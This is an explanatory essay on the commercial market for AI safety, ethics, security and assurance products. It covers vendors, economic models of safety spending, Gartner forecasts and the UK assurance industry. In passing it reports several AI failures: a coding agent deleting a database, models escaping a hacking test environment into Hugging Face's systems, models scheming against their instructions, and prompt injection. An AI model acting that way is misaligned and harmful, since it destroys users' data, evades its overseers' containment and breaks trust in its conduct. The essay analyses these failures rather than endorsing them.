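# The near-term market for AI safety and ethics products, and how funders and firms weigh AI risks against other risks

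## What a market for AI safety and ethics would mean

AI safety and AI ethics are overlapping fields concerned with harm from artificial intelligence. AI safety mostly deals with systems that behave in ways nobody intended, up to and including catastrophes, while AI ethics mostly deals with unfair decisions, lost privacy and other wrongs to the people a system affects. AI developers pay for some of this work by employing their own researchers, and grant-makers fund some without expecting a financial return. The rest depends on companies that buy a tool or service because they expect to be better off with it.

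People disagree about how much customers will pay, and about whether AI does enough harm to justify the expense. In *Should you start a for-profit AI safety org*, Kat Woods, who advises people on careers in AI safety, argues that buyers usually want to improve their own lives immediately and do not care whether a purchase improves the world. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), a qualitative study, found that technology workers responsible for ethics struggled to get it prioritized in companies focused on product launches, and had difficulty measuring it in numbers. In *On AI Ethics and Regulation*, Konstantine Arkoudas argued in 2024 that AI had so far done far less damage than badly written ordinary software.

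Investors and some developers see a market for AI safety. Geoff Ralston, in *How profits can drive AI safety*, compares the field with cybersecurity, which he says is a $300 billion industry. His Safe AI Fund buys stakes in companies that make safeguards for AI. Kahn (2025), in *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'*, reports that Salesforce's customers, especially in finance and health care, pressed the software company to work more closely with Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, because they thought Claude was more secure than its rivals.

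The disagreement is partly over who benefits, since Woods means a benefit to the world at large, while Salesforce's customers wanted one for themselves.

### Five kinds of product

A model provider develops an AI model and sells access to it. A deploying firm uses that model in its own products or operations. Deploying firms are the likely buyers of most of the products discussed below.

An AI safety product is something sold to stop an AI system from causing unintended or catastrophic harm, such as a tool for testing a model, monitoring it, or working out what happens inside it (interpretability). Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models, is building software to monitor and control coding agents, which are AI programs that write and run code with little supervision. The natural buyer is a company that runs such agents on live systems. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo cites an incident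 at the coding platform Replit in which an agent deleted a database (*The case for AGI safety products*).

AI ethics products find or reduce unfairness, privacy violations, opacity or other wrongs to the people an AI system affects. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute gives the example of a lender that wants a fair lending algorithm. A supplier can test the algorithm with regression, a statistical method that can estimate whether, for example, an applicant's sex predicts the credit limit among people with similar finances. After customers complained of sexism in 2019, New York's financial regulator used regression on 400,000 Apple Card applications and, according to Arkoudas, found no discrimination. A lender that buys such a test in advance can use the results to respond to complaints.

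AI security protects AI systems, and the data and tools they can reach, against attack and misuse. One common attack is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a document or message that the AI system will read. The product Lakera Guard screens for these attacks, and a typical buyer would be a start-up whose software reads contracts for law firms. Flo and Rudolf, two founders who spent a month exploring insurance for AI, considered requiring their policyholders to use a product like this.

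AI assurance means testing, auditing or certification that a firm buys to give customers, insurers or regulators evidence about how an AI system behaves. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which Upstarts Media profiled at its launch, combines certification against a standard with insurance. A start-up selling AI agents might buy both to reassure a cautious client. Because the evidence has to convince outsiders, it matters who produces it. Martin Cooper, describing a UK government report on the assurance market, notes that members of the public in its focus groups distrusted checks done only by profit-seeking developers.

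An AI governance platform, such as the one Credo AI sells, is software that records a company's AI systems and checks them against internal rules and the law. The typical buyer is a large company whose departments have adopted more AI tools than head office can keep track of.

These categories overlap. Anthropic, for example, runs additional AI models alongside Claude that screen users' messages for attempts to get around its rules and check Claude's answers before they go out. Kahn writes that many business customers feel such measures make it harder to get bioweapon instructions, company secrets or hate speech out of Claude. A vendor could sell the same filter as a safety product that guards against bioweapon instructions, a security product that protects company secrets, or an ethics product that screens out hate speech. Adding a log of every blocked answer would make the filter part of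 a governance platform, and if an outside laboratory measures how often it fails, the customer is buying assurance.

Sellers choose among these names to suit the buyer. One commenter on the blog of BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, advised founders to start by selling security, because companies already worry about the security of their AI and pay to protect it. New Market Pitch's *AI Safety*, a guide from a seller of market reports, lists both Anthropic and Credo AI among the top AI safety start-ups. The total "AI safety revenue" for such a list would be very different without Anthropic.

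Actual failures cross the boundaries too. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* describes how, in July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills when the models broke out of the test environment and into some of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident was a safety failure for OpenAI and a security breach for Hugging Face.

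Reliability is also easily confused with safety. Bloom (2026), in *AI: Reliable or Reliably Unsafe?*, distinguishes a system that performs consistently from one whose performance is acceptable for the people it affects. A hiring tool that wrongly rejects the same kind of applicant every time is reliable but unacceptable for those applicants. Companies pay for reliability, and Anthropic's managers present it as inseparable from safety. But Kahn also reports that customers choose Claude largely because it does better at tasks they care about, above all coding, so Anthropic's sales are weak evidence of demand for safety itself.

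### Three meanings of "there is a market"

Someone who claims that a market for AI safety and ethics products exists may mean that somebody pays for them, that suppliers can stay in business on what customers pay, or that the purchases reduce the harms that matter most. Writers on both sides switch between these claims without saying so.

The easiest part of a market to establish is that somebody pays. Flo and Rudolf held 20 interviews with possible customers for AI insurance. Several companies that make AI tools for lawyers wanted a policy and would have paid for one immediately, although at least one needed it mainly to satisfy a contract. Many others had given little thought to harm from AI.

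"Near-term market" here means buyers willing to pay, now or within about three years, enough to sustain a supplier without donations. This is a harder test than having willing buyers. Flo and Rudolf had those but gave up because they found no reinsurer (a company that insures insurers) to back the policies. Tess.Design's *Learnings from Paying Artists Royalties for AI-Generated Art* describes an ethics venture, a marketplace for AI images that paid artists a 50% royalty whenever someone used their style. The marketplace opened in May 2024 and closed in January 2026.

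The number of suppliers can overstate the size of the market. Cooper reports that only 84 of the 524 firms in the UK government's estimate of the assurance market specialise in it. The others may earn most of their revenue from other work. Start-ups can also run on investors' money for years before revenue from customers can sustain them. In January 2025, Andon Labs, which tests AI agents, described the AI safety market as "currently very small" but predicted strong growth.

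A supplier may prosper without reducing the most serious harms. Hobbhahn argues that the case for commercial safety work depends on whether lessons from today's customers will apply to much more capable systems that could automate AI safety research. He thinks they will in some fields. A good monitoring system can be adapted to new kinds of failure, and access controls that stop a dishonest employee also restrain a misbehaving model. He also describes how a company that starts by selling safety tests to AI developers might drift into selling capability tests and training environments, because developers ask for those too and pay more for them. He thinks theory and most governance research should stay out of for-profit companies.

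In *AI safety needs startups*, Lysander Mawby and Josh Landes answer that non-profits drift too, since they can please funders for years while working on the wrong problem. A company without sales, they argue, soon learns that nobody wants its product. That is a real advantage, but a sale shows only that the product solved a problem for the buyer, not how it affected anyone else. Even Ralston concedes that some of the gravest dangers, including existential threats from misaligned systems, are "unlikely to yield to purely profit-driven solutions".

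### Why buyers may pay too little

Well-informed buyers can still buy less protection than society would want. One reason is externalities, the harms or benefits of a transaction that fall on people outside it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent. According to *Why AI safety should be for profit*, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, produced 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days in the winter of 2025–26, after the release of such a feature. Users got the images and xAI got the traffic, but the harm fell on women outside the transaction. xAI restricted the feature after California's attorney general opened an investigation.

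Public goods raise a different difficulty. A public good benefits people whether or not they have paid for it, and one person's use of it leaves no less for others. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) describes competing travel agencies whose chatbots all run on one provider's model. When a customer asks about cancelling a booking, the model may give legal advice it is not qualified to give. Extra safety training by the provider protects every agency, whereas an agency that retrains its own copy on private data protects only itself.

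Suppose ten agencies each lose $20,000 a year to such answers, and the provider could end the problem for $100,000. Together the agencies would save $200,000 in the first year, but any agency that paid the whole bill itself would lose money that year, and each would prefer that a rival pay. The provider can exclude agencies that don't subscribe, so the fix is a public good only among its customers, and the provider may recover part of the cost through access fees. Tsoy's analysis covers everyday errors like these but not catastrophes.

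Catastrophes carry tail risk, a small probability of very large harm, which past loss records may not show. *AI Safety Is Underfunded by Design* (Baker, 2026) quotes an example from the policy writer Dean Ball in which an attacker uses an Anthropic model for a cyberattack that does $5 trillion of damage, when the company is worth $800 billion. If the chance of that attack were, for illustration, one in a thousand each year, the expected damage would be $5 billion a year. But the company cannot lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss would be at most $800 million a year, and an owner who considers only the company's finances would have no reason to spend more than that on prevention.

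At the same odds, a ten-year record of losses would have a 99% chance of containing no such attack. This may help explain why, according to Kolt (2024), well-documented harms, such as racial bias in tools that predict reoffending, attract significant resources, while larger dangers to infrastructure or democratic institutions attract far fewer.

### Two comparisons

Whether AI deserves the money depends on what else the money could do, and two quite different comparisons appear in the debate.

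One argument compares AI harms with the harms of other software. Arkoudas lists two crashes of the Boeing 737 Max, in which flight-control software was a chief cause and 346 people died, and a bug that cost the trading firm Knight Capital $440 million in less than an hour. Benedict Evans, in *The problem of AI ethics*, adds the British Post Office, which relied on faulty accounting software to prosecute its branch managers for theft. Courts convicted close to a thousand people. Evans remarks that nobody responded by founding a field of database ethics, and he blames the institutions that refused to admit the bugs.

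Both men were writing in 2024, before the Grok images and the intrusion at Hugging Face, so their tally is out of date on the AI side. Newer figures would not fix the comparison, because it sets decades of damage from software in general against a few years of damage from a technology that was still spreading. Aviation, medical and nuclear software also already have regulators, as Arkoudas points out in *AI Risks vs the Risks of Plain Bad Code*, so their losses are what remains after a great deal of spending on safety. A company dividing its budget needs to know how much harm the next dollar would prevent, and the totals don't measure that.

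Grant-makers weigh AI against pandemics, nuclear weapons and any other cause they could fund. The best-known ranking is a one-sentence statement from 2023 by the non-profit Center for AI Safety, which placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton signed it. Julian Togelius, a computer scientist at New York University whom Arkoudas quotes, objected that people have some evidence for the other dangers and an idea of how they would happen, but have neither for superintelligent AI. That objection has lost some force now that weak versions of failures theorists had predicted, such as models scheming against their instructions, have appeared. Hobbhahn dates the first of these to late 2024.

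Recorded losses from AI, meaning damage that a victim, company or authority has reported and counted, may be small compared with those from ordinary software, while the expected harm from AI is still large enough to justify a grant.

### What each kind of evidence can show

An economic model can show the direction of incentives under stated assumptions, but their strength in a real industry has to be measured. Market forecasts estimate spending, and the estimates depend on which products the forecaster counts. A signed contract is better evidence of demand than a survey answer, because buyers can state worries and intentions without spending anything. Venture deals show what investors expect customers to do later. Laws can quickly create buyers, including some who want a certificate but have no interest in what it certifies. The budgets of developers and grant-makers show their priorities,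 but not whether those priorities are right.

Loss records come closest to measuring harm, but they depend on someone reporting it. OpenAI disclosed the July incident publicly and to European regulators. A similar incident that a company kept quiet might not appear in the statistics.

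## Economic models of who pays for safety

Tsoy analyzes a case in which several travel agencies run their chatbots on one provider's model, and asks how much the provider and each agency would spend on safety training if they cared only about profit. When accidents happen, the agencies lose reputation or face penalties. The provider bears none of these losses directly, so it spends on safety only if it can recover the money through its fees.

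### A provider and its competing customers

Events happen in four stages. The provider first decides how much safety data to train its model on. It then bargains with each firm separately over an access fee. Next, each firm decides how much extra safety training to do with its own data. Finally, the firms compete by choosing how much to produce, and prices settle at the level where customers buy all of it (Cournot competition). Tsoy solves the stages in reverse order because each firm considers its later sales when deciding on safety.

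A firm's cost per unit of output, including accidents, is

c = a + b / n_eff^β

The term a is what a unit would cost with a perfectly trained model. The term b is the accident cost that training can remove, and n_eff is the effective amount of safety data behind the firm's chatbot. The exponent β measures how quickly the avoidable accident cost falls as the data grow. With β = 1, doubling the data halves that cost, while with β = 0.5, halving it takes four times the data.

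The provider and the firm both contribute to n_eff, which equals k + n^ρ. Here k is the number of data points the firm adds, and n is the number the provider used, counting the model's basic safety as the first point. The exponent ρ, between 0 and 1, reflects how well the provider's general training carries over to the firm's task. With ρ = 0.5, 10,000 of the provider's data points count as much as 100 of the firm's own.

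A firm keeps adding data until the next point costs as much as it saves. If each point costs λ, and a rise of one unit in c costs the firm A in profit, that happens when n_eff reaches

k_m = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β))

The firm wants more safety when accidents are expensive, when its profits are sensitive to costs, and when data are cheap. If the provider has already supplied part of k_m, the firm adds only the rest, and if the provider has supplied all of it, the firm adds nothing.

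### How much the firms spend

Competition enters through A. Suppose there are m firms, each producing Q units, and that their products are substitutes to a degree γ, where 0 would mean unrelated products and 1 identical ones. Then

A = 2(2 + γ(m−2))Q / [(2−γ)(2 + γ(m−1))]

Tsoy compares the result with two benchmarks. The first is the safety level that would maximise the combined profits of the provider and all the firms. The second would maximise "market welfare", which is those profits plus what consumers gain from buying the product. Each benchmark uses the same formula for k_m but replaces A:

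A^ind = 2Q / (2 + γ(m−1))

A^mw = (3 + γ(m−1))Q / (2 + γ(m−1))

When β = 1, k_m is the square root of bA/λ. The table below shows two cases that use the same invented values for accident costs, market size and data costs. A firm in the crowded market sells less than half as much as one in the two-firm market.

| | Two firms, γ = 0.5 | Five firms, γ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.07Q | 1.41Q |
| A^ind | 0.80Q | 0.38Q |
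| A^mw | 1.40Q | 1.19Q |
| Data points each firm wants (k_m) | 1,033 | 823 |
| Best for industry profit | 894 | 430 |
| Best for market welfare | 1,183 | 757 |

Two firms with fairly different products choose about 15% more safety than would maximise industry profit and about 13% less than would maximise market welfare. Five firms with similar products choose about 91% more than the profit-maximising level and about 9% more than the welfare-maximising level.

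The firms exceed the industry's optimum because a safer chatbot lowers an agency's costs and lets it take customers from its rivals. The agency profits from both, but the industry gains little when customers only move between its members. The effect grows with the number of firms and the similarity of their products. Two firms never reach the market-welfare level, however similar their products are, and three exceed it only if γ is above about 0.78. Competition also lowers each firm's sales, which gives it less reason to spend on anything. Each firm in the crowded market trains its chatbot on about a fifth less data than a firm in the two-firm market.

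Market welfare leaves out direct harm to consumers, such as the money a traveller loses after a chatbot gives wrong advice about a cancellation. Tsoy adds this harm in an appendix. If training can remove all of this harm, the same formulas imply that the 9% surplus in the five-firm market becomes a shortfall once uncompensated harm to consumers exceeds about 22% of the firms' own avoidable accident costs. But safer chatbots are also cheaper to run, so firms sell more, and where training cannot prevent much of the harm, the extra sales bring extra accidents.

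### The provider's shortfall

The provider's training helps every firm at once, so it ought to be the cheapest place to buy safety. But the provider collects only part of what it saves the firms. Its share depends on its bargaining power, φ, which runs from 0 to 1. As long as the firms are still doing some safety training themselves, a provider that charges flat subscription fees chooses

n_s = (mφρλ/λ_p)^(1/(1−ρ))

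where λ_p is its own cost per data point. The best level for both the industry and market welfare, given how the firms respond, has the same formula without φ (for market welfare, this requires that the firms' own target is not below the market-welfare level, as in the five-firm case). With φ = 0.5 and ρ = 0.5, the provider's level is 0.5 squared, or a quarter, of the best one.

Suppose, in the five-firm market, that a data point costs a firm $10 and the provider 5 cents. The provider spends about $3,125 and each firm about $5,734, for a total of roughly $31,800. If the provider spent $12,500 instead, each firm could spend $2,500 less without making its chatbot less safe, and the total would fall to about $28,700. But the provider would pay an extra $9,375 and get back only $6,250, its half of the firms' $12,500 saving, so doing what is best for the group would leave it $3,125 worse off.

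The firms would be willing to pay the difference together, but each bargains alone over its own fee. Charging by the token (the unit of text that AI models process) lowers safety further, because it raises the cost of every sale and the firms produce less. In this example, it would cut the provider's safety level from a quarter of the best level to about an eighth.

The shortfall wastes money here but does not make the chatbots less safe, because the firms make up the difference to k_m. It would make them less safe if the provider's data were so cheap, or its customers so numerous, that the firms stopped training altogether, because the provider would then set the safety level by itself. With the same bargaining power and five-firm market, its effective training would be about 16% below the market-welfare level.

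Tsoy suggests that a government could subsidise the provider's safety work and recover part of the cost by taxing the companies involved. In this analysis, moving some existing liability from the firms to the provider would achieve nothing, because the provider would raise its fees to cover the cost. Replacing the provider with a free, downloadable model would remove the shared contribution, so each firm would have to reach k_m by itself.

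Besides leaving out catastrophes, Tsoy assumes that errors become rarer in a predictable way as training data grow. Tsoy also assumes that the firms are identical, that none drives another out of business, and that more safety training never makes a chatbot less useful. Tsoy does not estimate any of the quantities from real companies, so the percentages above illustrate how the incentives work but are not estimates for any actual industry.

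### Can a weak safety rule lower safety?

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows how a regulator's attempt to correct a shortfall with a minimum standard can go wrong. The paper studies one provider and one specialist, a firm that adapts the provider's model to a particular use. Safety is a single number that starts at zero. The provider raises it first, the specialist then raises it further, and each pays the square of the amount it adds. Revenue equals the final safety level, and the two companies agree on how to share the revenue before either invests.

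With revenue split equally and no regulation, each company adds 0.25. Final safety is 0.5 and each earns a profit of 0.1875.

Now suppose a regulator requires the specialist's product to reach a safety level of 0.49, slightly below its current 0.5, and asks nothing of the provider. The provider can then contribute nothing to safety and leave the specialist to reach 0.49 alone. The specialist pays 0.2401 to do so, receives 0.245 in revenue, and keeps just enough profit to stay in business. The provider's profit rises to 0.245, and final safety falls to 0.49.

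That is a small drop, but with this split any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers safety, and one just above 0.375 lowers it by about a quarter. Laufer and colleagues prove that some minimum lowers safety for any split that gives both companies part of the revenue. The example also holds when the companies bargain over the split knowing what the rule will be.

Requirements on both companies can work much better. If the provider must reach 0.5 and the specialist 1, final safety doubles and each company's profit rises to 0.25. A promise could not achieve this, because the specialist moves last. Once the provider had reached 0.5, the specialist could increase its profit to 0.3125 by stopping at 0.75, leaving the provider with 0.125. A binding rule prevents the specialist from stopping early. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why some companies openly ask for regulation.

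In Tsoy's analysis, a minimum standard never reduces safety investment. Tsoy attributes the difference from Laufer and colleagues' result to their use of quadratic costs and their treatment of competition and bargaining.

In Tsoy's model, firms make up for a provider's neglect even when no law requires it, because they always want to reach safety level k_m. A legal minimum below k_m therefore has no effect. In the other analysis, without a rule, the specialist adds the same 0.25 whatever the provider has done. It makes up for the provider's neglect only when the rule requires it to, and the provider takes advantage of that requirement.

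The two analyses also differ in when the parties bargain. In Tsoy's model, the provider invests first and negotiates its fee afterwards. If a strict standard makes safety work more expensive for the firms, the provider can charge more for having done some of it already. In the other analysis, the companies agree on their shares before investing, so the provider gets nothing extra for saving the specialist money.

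Researchers could test which account fits better by checking whether deploying firms do more safety work when their provider does less. If firms do a fixed amount regardless, a weak rule aimed only at them is risky. In both analyses, a standard that is too strict causes firms to stop using the model or the provider to leave the market. Both assume perfect compliance, and neither covers how real regulators carry out audits or set fines.

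### The 37% ceiling on security spending

A customer that bears the whole cost of an accident will still spend much less than that cost on preventing it. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, calculated how much less for ordinary computer security. A firm expects to lose vL, where v is the chance that an attack would succeed and L is the possible loss multiplied by the chance of an attack. Spending z on protection lowers the chance of success from v to S. The firm chooses z to maximise its net benefit, (v − S)L − z.

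The answer depends on how quickly S falls. In one family of cases

S = v / (αz + 1)^β

where α and β measure how productive the spending is. Tsoy's accident costs follow the same form. The best level of spending is never more than (β/(β+1))^(β+1) of the expected loss. That comes to 25% when β = 1 and climbs towards 1/e, or about 37%, as β increases. Gordon and Loeb found the same 37% ceiling in a second family, in which very vulnerable information is so expensive to protect that a firm may do better to leave it alone.

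In one of their examples, β is 1, α is 0.00001 and L is $400,000. If an attack is certain to succeed without more protection, the firm should spend $100,000, or 25% of its expected loss. If the chance of success is one half, it should spend about $41,000, or 21% of an expected loss of $200,000. If the chance is one quarter, it should spend nothing, even though it expects to lose $100,000, because the first dollar of protection would reduce that loss by only a dollar.

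The ceiling rests on several conditions:

- Each additional dollar has to buy less protection than the one before.
- The firm must already have some security in place, so that it faces no fixed cost before the spending starts to work.
- It must be risk-neutral, meaning that it cares only about average losses.
- The possible loss cannot be catastrophic.
- The firm counts only its own losses and ignores the chance that attackers will change their methods in response.

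Even under these conditions, the 37% limit does not hold for every pattern of diminishing returns. Willemson's *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* shows cases that meet the original mathematical assumptions but justify spending up to 50% of the expected loss, or close to 100% if one technical requirement is relaxed. His cases start from threats that a firm can remove entirely for a limited sum, which makes it worth spending nearly the whole expected loss to do so. According to *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016), the mathematicians Lelarge and Baryshnikov later extended the 37% result to a large range of other cases. The 37% figure is best treated as a rule of thumb for gradual improvements.

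Gordon and Loeb's rule implies that well-informed customers will spend much less on AI safety products than they expect to lose from AI failures. If deploying firms expected AI failures to cost them $1 billion a year, and the rule's conditions held, they would have reason to spend at most about $370 million on prevention, and possibly far less. Gordon and Loeb also warn that security vendors naturally emphasise the largest possible losses, which are typically about ten times the expected losses.

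Harm to others raises the amount society would want a firm to spend on security. Gordon, Loeb and colleagues (2015), in *Externalities and the Magnitude of Cyber Security Underinvestment by Private Sector Firms*, calculate that the increase is at most 37% of the expected loss to others. If a firm expects $200,000 of damage to itself and $1 million to others, its own interest justifies spending up to about $74,000, while society might want it to spend as much as $444,000. A vendor could not expect the firm to pay the other $370,000 voluntarily.

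### How far customer demand answers market failure

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) argues that companies have too little reason to prevent harm that falls on outsiders, is spread over many people, appears late or is hard to trace. It adds that a developer that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious rival, and that governments face similar pressure when they see AI as a contest between countries. Courts may not make up for these weak incentives, because responsibility is divided among model developers, application builders, deployers and users, and a victim may be unable to connect an injury to a particular design choice.

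Tsoy's formula can be used to test how much of this problem customers can correct. Deploying firms demand safety in proportion to b only if they bear that cost themselves. When an agency's chatbot gives bad advice and the agency loses business, the agency bears most of the harm and can buy protection. The Salesforce customers who wanted a more secure model were in a similar position. There was almost no incentive to protect the women in Grok's sexualised images until an investigation began.

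Most cases lie in between, and there demand is stronger than one might expect. With β = 1, k_m is proportional to the square root of b, so a firm that bears only a tenth of the avoidable harm will, other things equal, choose about 32% of the safety data it would choose if it bore all of it. The first protections are the most valuable, and even a firm with a weak incentive will buy them. But avoidable accidents would still be about three times as common as if the firm bore all the harm.

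Customers also must be able to recognise a safer product. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which researchers trained language models to sound warmer. Errors such as unsafe medical advice or support for conspiracy theories became 10 to 30 percentage points more common, but the models scored about as well on standard tests as more reliable ones. A company choosing a chatbot by its test scores would have seen little difference. Developers know more about training data and internal test results than they publish, so even a careful buyer may be unable to tell which product is safer. In Tsoy's model, firms know exactly how much accidents cost and how far training reduces them.

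The two works appear to disagree about competition because they describe different rivals. Tsoy's competitors are firms that deploy AI and pay for accidents, so safety lowers their costs, and Tsoy finds that rivalry raises safety spending above what the industry would prefer. The competitors in the *International AI Safety Report* are mainly developers racing to release new models. Testing slows them down, and Bengio and colleagues see competition as a reason for them to cut corners. Tsoy's model has only one provider, and an extension to several changes the fees but doesn't include a race to release first, so the analysis offers no evidence against the concern that racing developers will cut corners. Several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures despite the pressure, though Bengio and colleagues find little evidence yet on how well these work over the long term.

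Customer demand is least likely to fund protection against catastrophes. Neither Tsoy nor Gordon and Loeb cover them. A firm that deploys AI would bear only a small part of the damage, and it could not easily protect itself by choosing a different supplier. Bengio and colleagues point out that a few models now support applications in health care, finance and education, so one fault can spread through all of them, and that models from separate developers may share the same weaknesses. A hospital might pay to keep its own system running, but it has little reason to pay to prevent the same failure elsewhere.

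## Market forecasts, buyer surveys and pricing experiments

Gartner, a research firm that sells advice to both buyers and vendors of technology, forecast in August 2026 that organisations would spend $2.8 billion on "securing AI" that year, up 83% from 2025. It forecast spending of $4.8 billion in 2027 (Gartner, 2026).

### What "securing AI" includes

Gartner names four segments and puts the remaining money under "other". The last column gives the usual purpose of each kind of product.

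| Segment | 2026 | 2027 | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI application security | $508m | $851m | Protecting AI applications from attacks such as prompt injection |
| AI usage control | $433m | $749m | Controlling which AI tools employees use and what data they enter |
| AI governance platforms | $275m | $462m | Recording AI systems and checking them against rules and laws |
| AI gateways | $251m | $429m | Managing and screening traffic between a company's software and AI models |
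| Other | $1,368m | $2,292m | Gartner does not specify |
| Total | $2,835m | $4,783m | |

Governance platforms are the only segment that clearly serves the aims of AI ethics. A company might use one to find every hiring tool its departments have adopted and check whether anyone has tested them for bias. The segment makes up about 10% of the market, and specialist ethics firms may not get most of that. Gartner expects large vendors to keep their lead in governance by adding AI features to products that companies already own.

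Application security mostly protects against attackers, but it overlaps with AI safety. Software that checks an agent's actions in real time can stop a hijacked agent from deleting a database, and it might also stop an agent from deleting one by mistake. Usage control and gateways are mainly ordinary security and IT management, although keeping patients' records out of a public chatbot also protects the patients.

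The "other" segment is almost half of the total and could contain more safety and ethics products. Even if it consisted entirely of such products, it and governance platforms would total only $1.6 billion. The forecast covers software and platforms, so it leaves out the salaries of safety researchers at AI developers.

Companies spend far more on security in general than on securing AI. Gartner's September forecast for all information security spending in 2026 was $247.5 billion, according to Software Strategies Blog's *Security vendors are outgrowing Gartner’s 12.7% forecast*, which summarises reports for Gartner's clients. Securing AI would be 1.1% of that. Gartner's July 2025 forecast for 2026 was about 3% lower, at $240 billion (Gartner, 2025), so using it instead would hardly change the share.

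The gap between spending on securing AI and spending on AI itself is even wider. In May, Gartner (2026) forecast $2.6 trillion of AI spending worldwide for 2026, of which securing AI would account for about $1.09 in every $1,000. More than half of the $2.6 trillion pays for infrastructure, much of which technology companies buy for their own use. Spending on securing AI equals about 0.6% of the $453 billion for AI software alone.

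Whether companies are spending too little depends on how much they expect to lose, so a small share alone does not prove that they are. Under Gordon and Loeb's 37% rule of thumb, spending $2.8 billion would be justified only if buyers expected to lose at least $7.7 billion a year without the extra protection.

### Why the estimates clash

In February, Gartner's *Global AI Regulations Fuel Billion-Dollar Market for AI Governance Platforms* (2026) put 2026 spending on AI governance at $492 million, but Gartner's August forecast has only $275 million for governance platforms. Gartner may have lowered its estimate or narrowed its definition. The news site IT-Online's version of the February announcement used the term "AI data governance", which could include software for managing data as well as software for managing AI systems.

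The two forecasts also assume very different growth. The February forecast has spending passing $1 billion by 2030, which requires growth of about 19% a year. In August, Gartner expected spending on governance platforms to grow by 68% in 2027 alone. If growth then slowed to 30% a year, that spending would also pass $1 billion in 2030, so the forecasts are compatible on the date even though they differ by 44% on current spending.

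The May forecast puts spending on "AI cybersecurity" at $51.3 billion in 2026. That is 18 times the figure for securing AI, apparently because most of it is for ordinary security products with AI built in, such as a program that uses AI to spot intruders on a company's network. A start-up that tests AI models would therefore overstate the size of its market if it quoted the $51 billion figure.

Category names can cause the same confusion. When Gartner first included securing AI in its general security forecast, in June, it put it in an existing category called Other Security Software. Software Strategies Blog's *Gartner’s $248.9B security forecast makes securing AI the only segment accelerating* (2026) calls this whole category "the securing AI segment" and reports that it will be the largest in enterprise security by 2029 and reach $37.6 billion in 2030. But the category was already worth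 $15.6 billion in 2025, when securing AI was worth about $1.5 billion. A later post on the same blog puts Gartner's 2030 forecast for securing AI alone at $16.4 billion, less than half as much.

*Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* (Karner, Knack and colleagues, 2026) cites the highest estimate, from modelling that puts the global market for AI assurance technology at $276 billion by 2030. Gartner expects the world to spend $372.8 billion on all information security that year, so the assurance market would be about three-quarters of that size. It would also be 17 times Gartner's figure for securing AI. Faster growth is unlikely to explain a gap that large, and the two estimates probably count very different things.

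Forecasters also have a commercial incentive to publish high estimates. Gartner sells market data to the vendors whose sales it predicts, and a large market forecast helps start-ups looking for investors. Gartner's announcements read partly like advertising for the products. Its February announcement calls governance platforms "a critical necessity", and the August one warns that AI projects without adequate controls face a high risk of failure. The figures may still be right, but the products are new, so there are few past forecasts to check against actual sales, and the estimates for 2026 deserve more confidence than those for 2030.

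### The UK's assurance industry

Cooper's figure of 524 assurance suppliers comes from *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), a study by the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Besides the 84 specialists, the total includes 225 AI developers, 182 diversified firms, and 33 companies that adopted AI and do some assurance in-house. DSIT left out universities and non-profits because they do not sell commercial services.

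These firms contribute an estimated £1.01 billion in gross value added, which is the value of what a firm produces minus what it buys from other firms. An auditor with £1 million in revenue that spends £300,000 on computing and other supplies adds £700,000. The 84 specialists account for £0.36 billion, or about £4.3 million each on average. Some of the rest may be work that developers and adopters do on their own systems, with no outside customer.

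A narrower definition gives far fewer suppliers. DSIT's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, published in September 2025, cites the department's 2024 analysis but puts the number of UK-based assurance firms at 161.

DSIT's projections also vary. The 2024 study projects that the industry will reach £6.53 billion by 2035 if it keeps growing at about its recent rate, which works out at 18% a year. DSIT's *Roadmap to trusted third-party AI assurance*, a statement to Parliament, puts the 2035 figure at up to £18.8 billion. That would require 30% annual growth and depends on the UK overcoming the barriers to AI adoption.

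Frontier Economics, which produced the 2024 estimate, doubts that the market will reach its potential unaided. Its *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK's AI assurance market* lists four obstacles: buyers and sellers have unequal information, some of the benefits go to people who do not pay, the future of the AI market is uncertain, and companies fail to coordinate. Economic models predict the first two, and wider adoption of AI does not remove either. The £18.8 billion is better read as a target than as a forecast. The government also has a stake in whether the market grows, since it presents assurance as a source of economic growth and exports.

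### Why companies buy

DSIT commissioned an online survey of 1,347 business leaders in seven industries, interviews with 30 more, and focus groups with 35 members of the public. The published survey results cover knowledge and confidence but not budgets. Only 44% of the leaders agreed that they felt comfortable demonstrating that their organisation's AI systems comply with existing UK regulations.

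They knew the general methods of assurance much better than those developed for AI:

- 98% were familiar with risk assessments.
- 94% were familiar with performance testing, and as many with compliance audits.
- 62% were familiar with bias audits.
- 37% were familiar with model cards, which are short documents describing what a model is for and how well it works.
- 35% were familiar with red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses.

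Red-teaming suppliers therefore have to explain the product to most customers before selling it. This fits the advice on BlueDot Impact's blog that founders begin with security, which companies already understand.

Most current buyers want assurance to limit damage to their reputation, according to Frontier Economics' analysis for DSIT. A company with this motive has more reason to prevent failures that customers or journalists will notice and blame on it than to look for a small bias in a credit model that no rejected applicant could detect.

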